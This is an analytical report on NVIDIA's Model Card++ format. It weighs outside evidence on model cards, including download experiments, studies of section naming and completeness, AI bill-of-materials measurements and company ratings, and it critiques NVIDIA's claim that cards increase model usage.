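Nobody outside NVIDIA appears to have evaluated Model Card++, either by checking a sample of the cards for accuracy or by testing whether the subcards help people choose a model. Outside comment on the format is brief, so most of the relevant evidence comes from research on other model cards.

The most detailed comment comes from Morishige, the Classmethod employee who sees the toolkit as a way to find gaps before release. Morishige considers the four subcards a reasonable choice because they match the subjects regulators ask about, so developers unsure what the law requires can use them as a checklist. Quality assurance, procurement and sometimes legal staff help decide whether to adopt a model in manufacturing projects, and a consistent format gives them a common basis for deciding.

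These arguments are sensible, but they rest on NVIDIA's own description and test results rather than on a case in which a company used the cards. Model Card++ also matches the law less closely than Morishige suggests. California's AB 2013 is about training data, and Model Card++ has much of that information in the Overview.

LatticeFlow AI's *NVIDIA / Trustworthy AI Safety Recipe*, an entry in an online atlas of AI frameworks, names Model Card++ as NVIDIA's documentation standard. Entries in the atlas can list risks, controls against those risks, and tests that a system can pass or fail. The NVIDIA entry has none of these "yet", probably because it is unfinished rather than because of a judgment about Model Card++.

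*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) singled out NVIDIA's PeopleNet card on NGC for praise because it describes the images the model can handle. NVIDIA gave the exact image dimensions and warned of problems with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects that are more than 20% hidden, and dark lighting. A developer can check a camera feed against limits like these. But an ordinary model card should have this information too, so the praise isn't evidence that the subcards are useful.

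### Ratings of NVIDIA as a company

Outside ratings of NVIDIA contain little about its cards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the companies' promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies published by the end of 2024, including model cards. NVIDIA scored 50%, the median. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

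Much of the score is unrelated to documentation. For example, NVIDIA got 0% for protecting its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Seven indicators on public reporting are closer to what a Model Card++ covers. They include whether a company reports limitations, safety evaluations and risks to society. Every company passed the indicator on capabilities, and all except Apple passed the one on inappropriate uses, so NVIDIA's passes on these two don't distinguish it from most other companies.

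Two other sources relate to the model cards even less directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published safety frameworks, including NVIDIA's risk framework, which refers to the model cards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. If these are the same twelve frameworks that METR lists, NVIDIA's score is in that range.

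Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' promises rather than their model cards. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This matters for the risk data that NVIDIA says it stores in its model cards, because if NVIDIA published its hazard scores, readers would also need to know which scores it considers too high.

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has ten indicators on information sharing, but NVIDIA isn't one of the nine companies it grades.

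### Do model cards increase usage?

Boone, NVIDIA's product manager for trustworthy AI, promotes Model Card++ in the article *What can AI models learn from food labels?* Boone writes that "research has shown that model cards increase model usage" but doesn't name the research.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment relevant to the claim. The researchers selected 42 popular Hugging Face models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the average length was roughly 600 words. The team added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

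Downloads can also change for reasons unrelated to the cards, so Liang and colleagues tracked 92 similar models that kept their sparse documentation. They divided each model's downloads by its earlier average, so that the most popular models would not dominate, and estimated the effect as

effect = change in models with new cards − change in control models

| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change in control models |
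|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| 2 | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | Not significant |

The estimated effect in the first batch is −0.2 percentage points, practically zero. In the second batch it is large and statistically significant, but the wide interval leaves its size uncertain. The average rise across all 42 models is about 12%, and nearly all of it comes from the 16 models in the second batch.

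Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and the control models went through the same holiday. Chance is at least as plausible with so few models, and the researchers call for larger randomised studies.

The same paper reports that about 43% of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a card, and that these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Cards may attract users, but developers also have more reason to document a model that many people already use.

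Boone's claim therefore goes further than this evidence supports. Liang and colleagues also didn't test NVIDIA's format. They added cards to models with little or no documentation, whereas NVIDIA adds subcards to a card that already describes the model, so the subcards could help much less.

Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that people made better decisions. A useful card could reduce downloads, for example if a hospital read that a model performs badly on scans of children and decided not to use it. A card with a clear code example could raise downloads without telling anyone about the model's weaknesses. A better test would be to have developers choose between models for a particular task, give only some of them the subcards, and count how many in each group picked a suitable model.

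### What fixed fields can and can't fix

One argument for a standard set of questions is that existing model cards are organised inconsistently. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about usage appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. To compare models, readers must first work out where each developer has put the information.

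Mamirov and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 essential fields for all high-impact models. Their findings support NVIDIA's use of fixed fields, although their study didn't cover Model Card++. A buyer who wants to compare two NVIDIA models on privacy knows which subcard to open, but comparison is harder when the rows differ, as they do between the short and long versions of the bias subcard.

The study also shows why fixed fields aren't enough. Mamirov and colleagues rated the information on each subject as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand a model's behaviour.

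Some of NVIDIA's subcards name the BBQ test but give no score, so a fixed field doesn't guarantee a detailed answer. Ratings on this three-level scale would give buyers more information than NVIDIA's yearly count of models that meet its standard. They could also be cheap. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on each field and spent less than $3 to cover 50 models. They don't report checking the votes against human ratings, so NVIDIA or an auditor would need to do that before using this method.

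In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) looked at which questions a model card should answer. They drew 43 ethical requirements from sources that included 26 guidelines and three documentation formats, then checked ten real cards against them. The 2018 model card proposal covers 20 of the requirements. Five cards that earlier studies had praised together cover only 13.

Puhlfürß and colleagues didn't examine Model Card++, but NVIDIA's subcards have fields for several subjects missing from all ten cards they did examine, including the involvement of affected groups and requests to delete personal data. The researchers' requirements include an explanation, though, which an entry of "None" doesn't provide.

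The comparison is less favourable on explainability. Puhlfürß and colleagues use the term for explanations of a model's predictions, including whom the explanations are for and how the developer tested their quality. None of the ten cards included this. NVIDIA's explainability subcard for its content-safety classifier describes how the model works, but Puhlfürß and colleagues would class most of its other fields as communication of capabilities, which is what ordinary cards already do best. A bank that must tell a customer why a model rejected a loan application also needs explanations of the model's predictions.

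Ten cards are too few to show how common these gaps are. Puhlfürß and colleagues also suggest that developers may see model cards as marketing, but they inferred this from the cards and didn't interview the developers.

### Machine-readable cards

NVIDIA says its MCG toolkit produces output that complies with CycloneDX, a standard for machine-readable lists of software components. Such a list for an AI model, called an AI bill of materials, can include the model's licence, datasets and limitations. Companies can use these lists to search and compare many models automatically.

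Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a different, open-source tool to generate these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models. All the lists had the fields CycloneDX requires, but the average completeness score was only 54.3 out of 100. The fields for model card information were the least complete, averaging 19.5%.

A count of filled fields can be misleading. The description field, for example, was present in 99.99% of the lists, but only 211 lists, or 0.22%, had a meaningful description instead of placeholder text.

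The tool, rather than the developers, is probably responsible for some of the gaps. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, whereas Bhat and colleagues found one in more than half of the documents they read. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may have affected their results. Their study shows that complying with CycloneDX doesn't guarantee useful content, but because of these limits it doesn't show how complete NVIDIA's cards are.

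### Why developers leave sections thin

Developers had neglected the same subjects for years. In 2022, Bhat and colleagues checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the 2018 proposal. The documents included 28 model cards from companies and 30 pieces of documentation that didn't claim to be model cards. About 35% of the documents discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave measurements.

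Bhat and colleagues attribute this to development teams putting more urgent goals first, such as getting a model to market quickly, even though they know documentation matters. Mamirov and colleagues add that disclosing details about data or training methods can help competitors, and that the people who have the needed information often work in separate teams. NVIDIA's approval process could help with the last problem if it brings those teams together before a release.

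A template alone may not improve documentation much. Hugging Face already called its documentation pages "model cards" and published guidance on writing them. Yet in the sample Bhat and colleagues studied, those pages were on average about as informative as GitHub documentation that never mentioned model cards.

Reminders during development look more promising. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that shows the sections of a model card next to a developer's code, with a short description of each section and links to good examples. In a test with 16 people, three of the eight who had DocML added ethical considerations to their cards, while none of the eight without it did. Two of those three noted that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs, which a buyer would want to know.

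This was a small laboratory study of about an hour per person, so it doesn't show whether the habit would last. It also tested whether people wrote about ethics, not whether they measured bias. But it suggests that NVIDIA's questions would work better if engineers saw them while still building the model.

*Building Trust* suggests that model cards could refer to safety or security audits for claims that need more support than the developer's word. NVIDIA already uses outside tools to test high-risk models, so its safety subcard could link to the results.

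Automation can also supply measurements if it starts early enough. Liang and colleagues found a section on environmental impact in only 2% of the 32,111 cards they studied, but the share was rising. Model-training software had written about 85% of these sections. NVIDIA could do the same for bias by having its evaluation software write BBQ scores directly into the subcard, so that an engineer would have to delete a score to leave it out.
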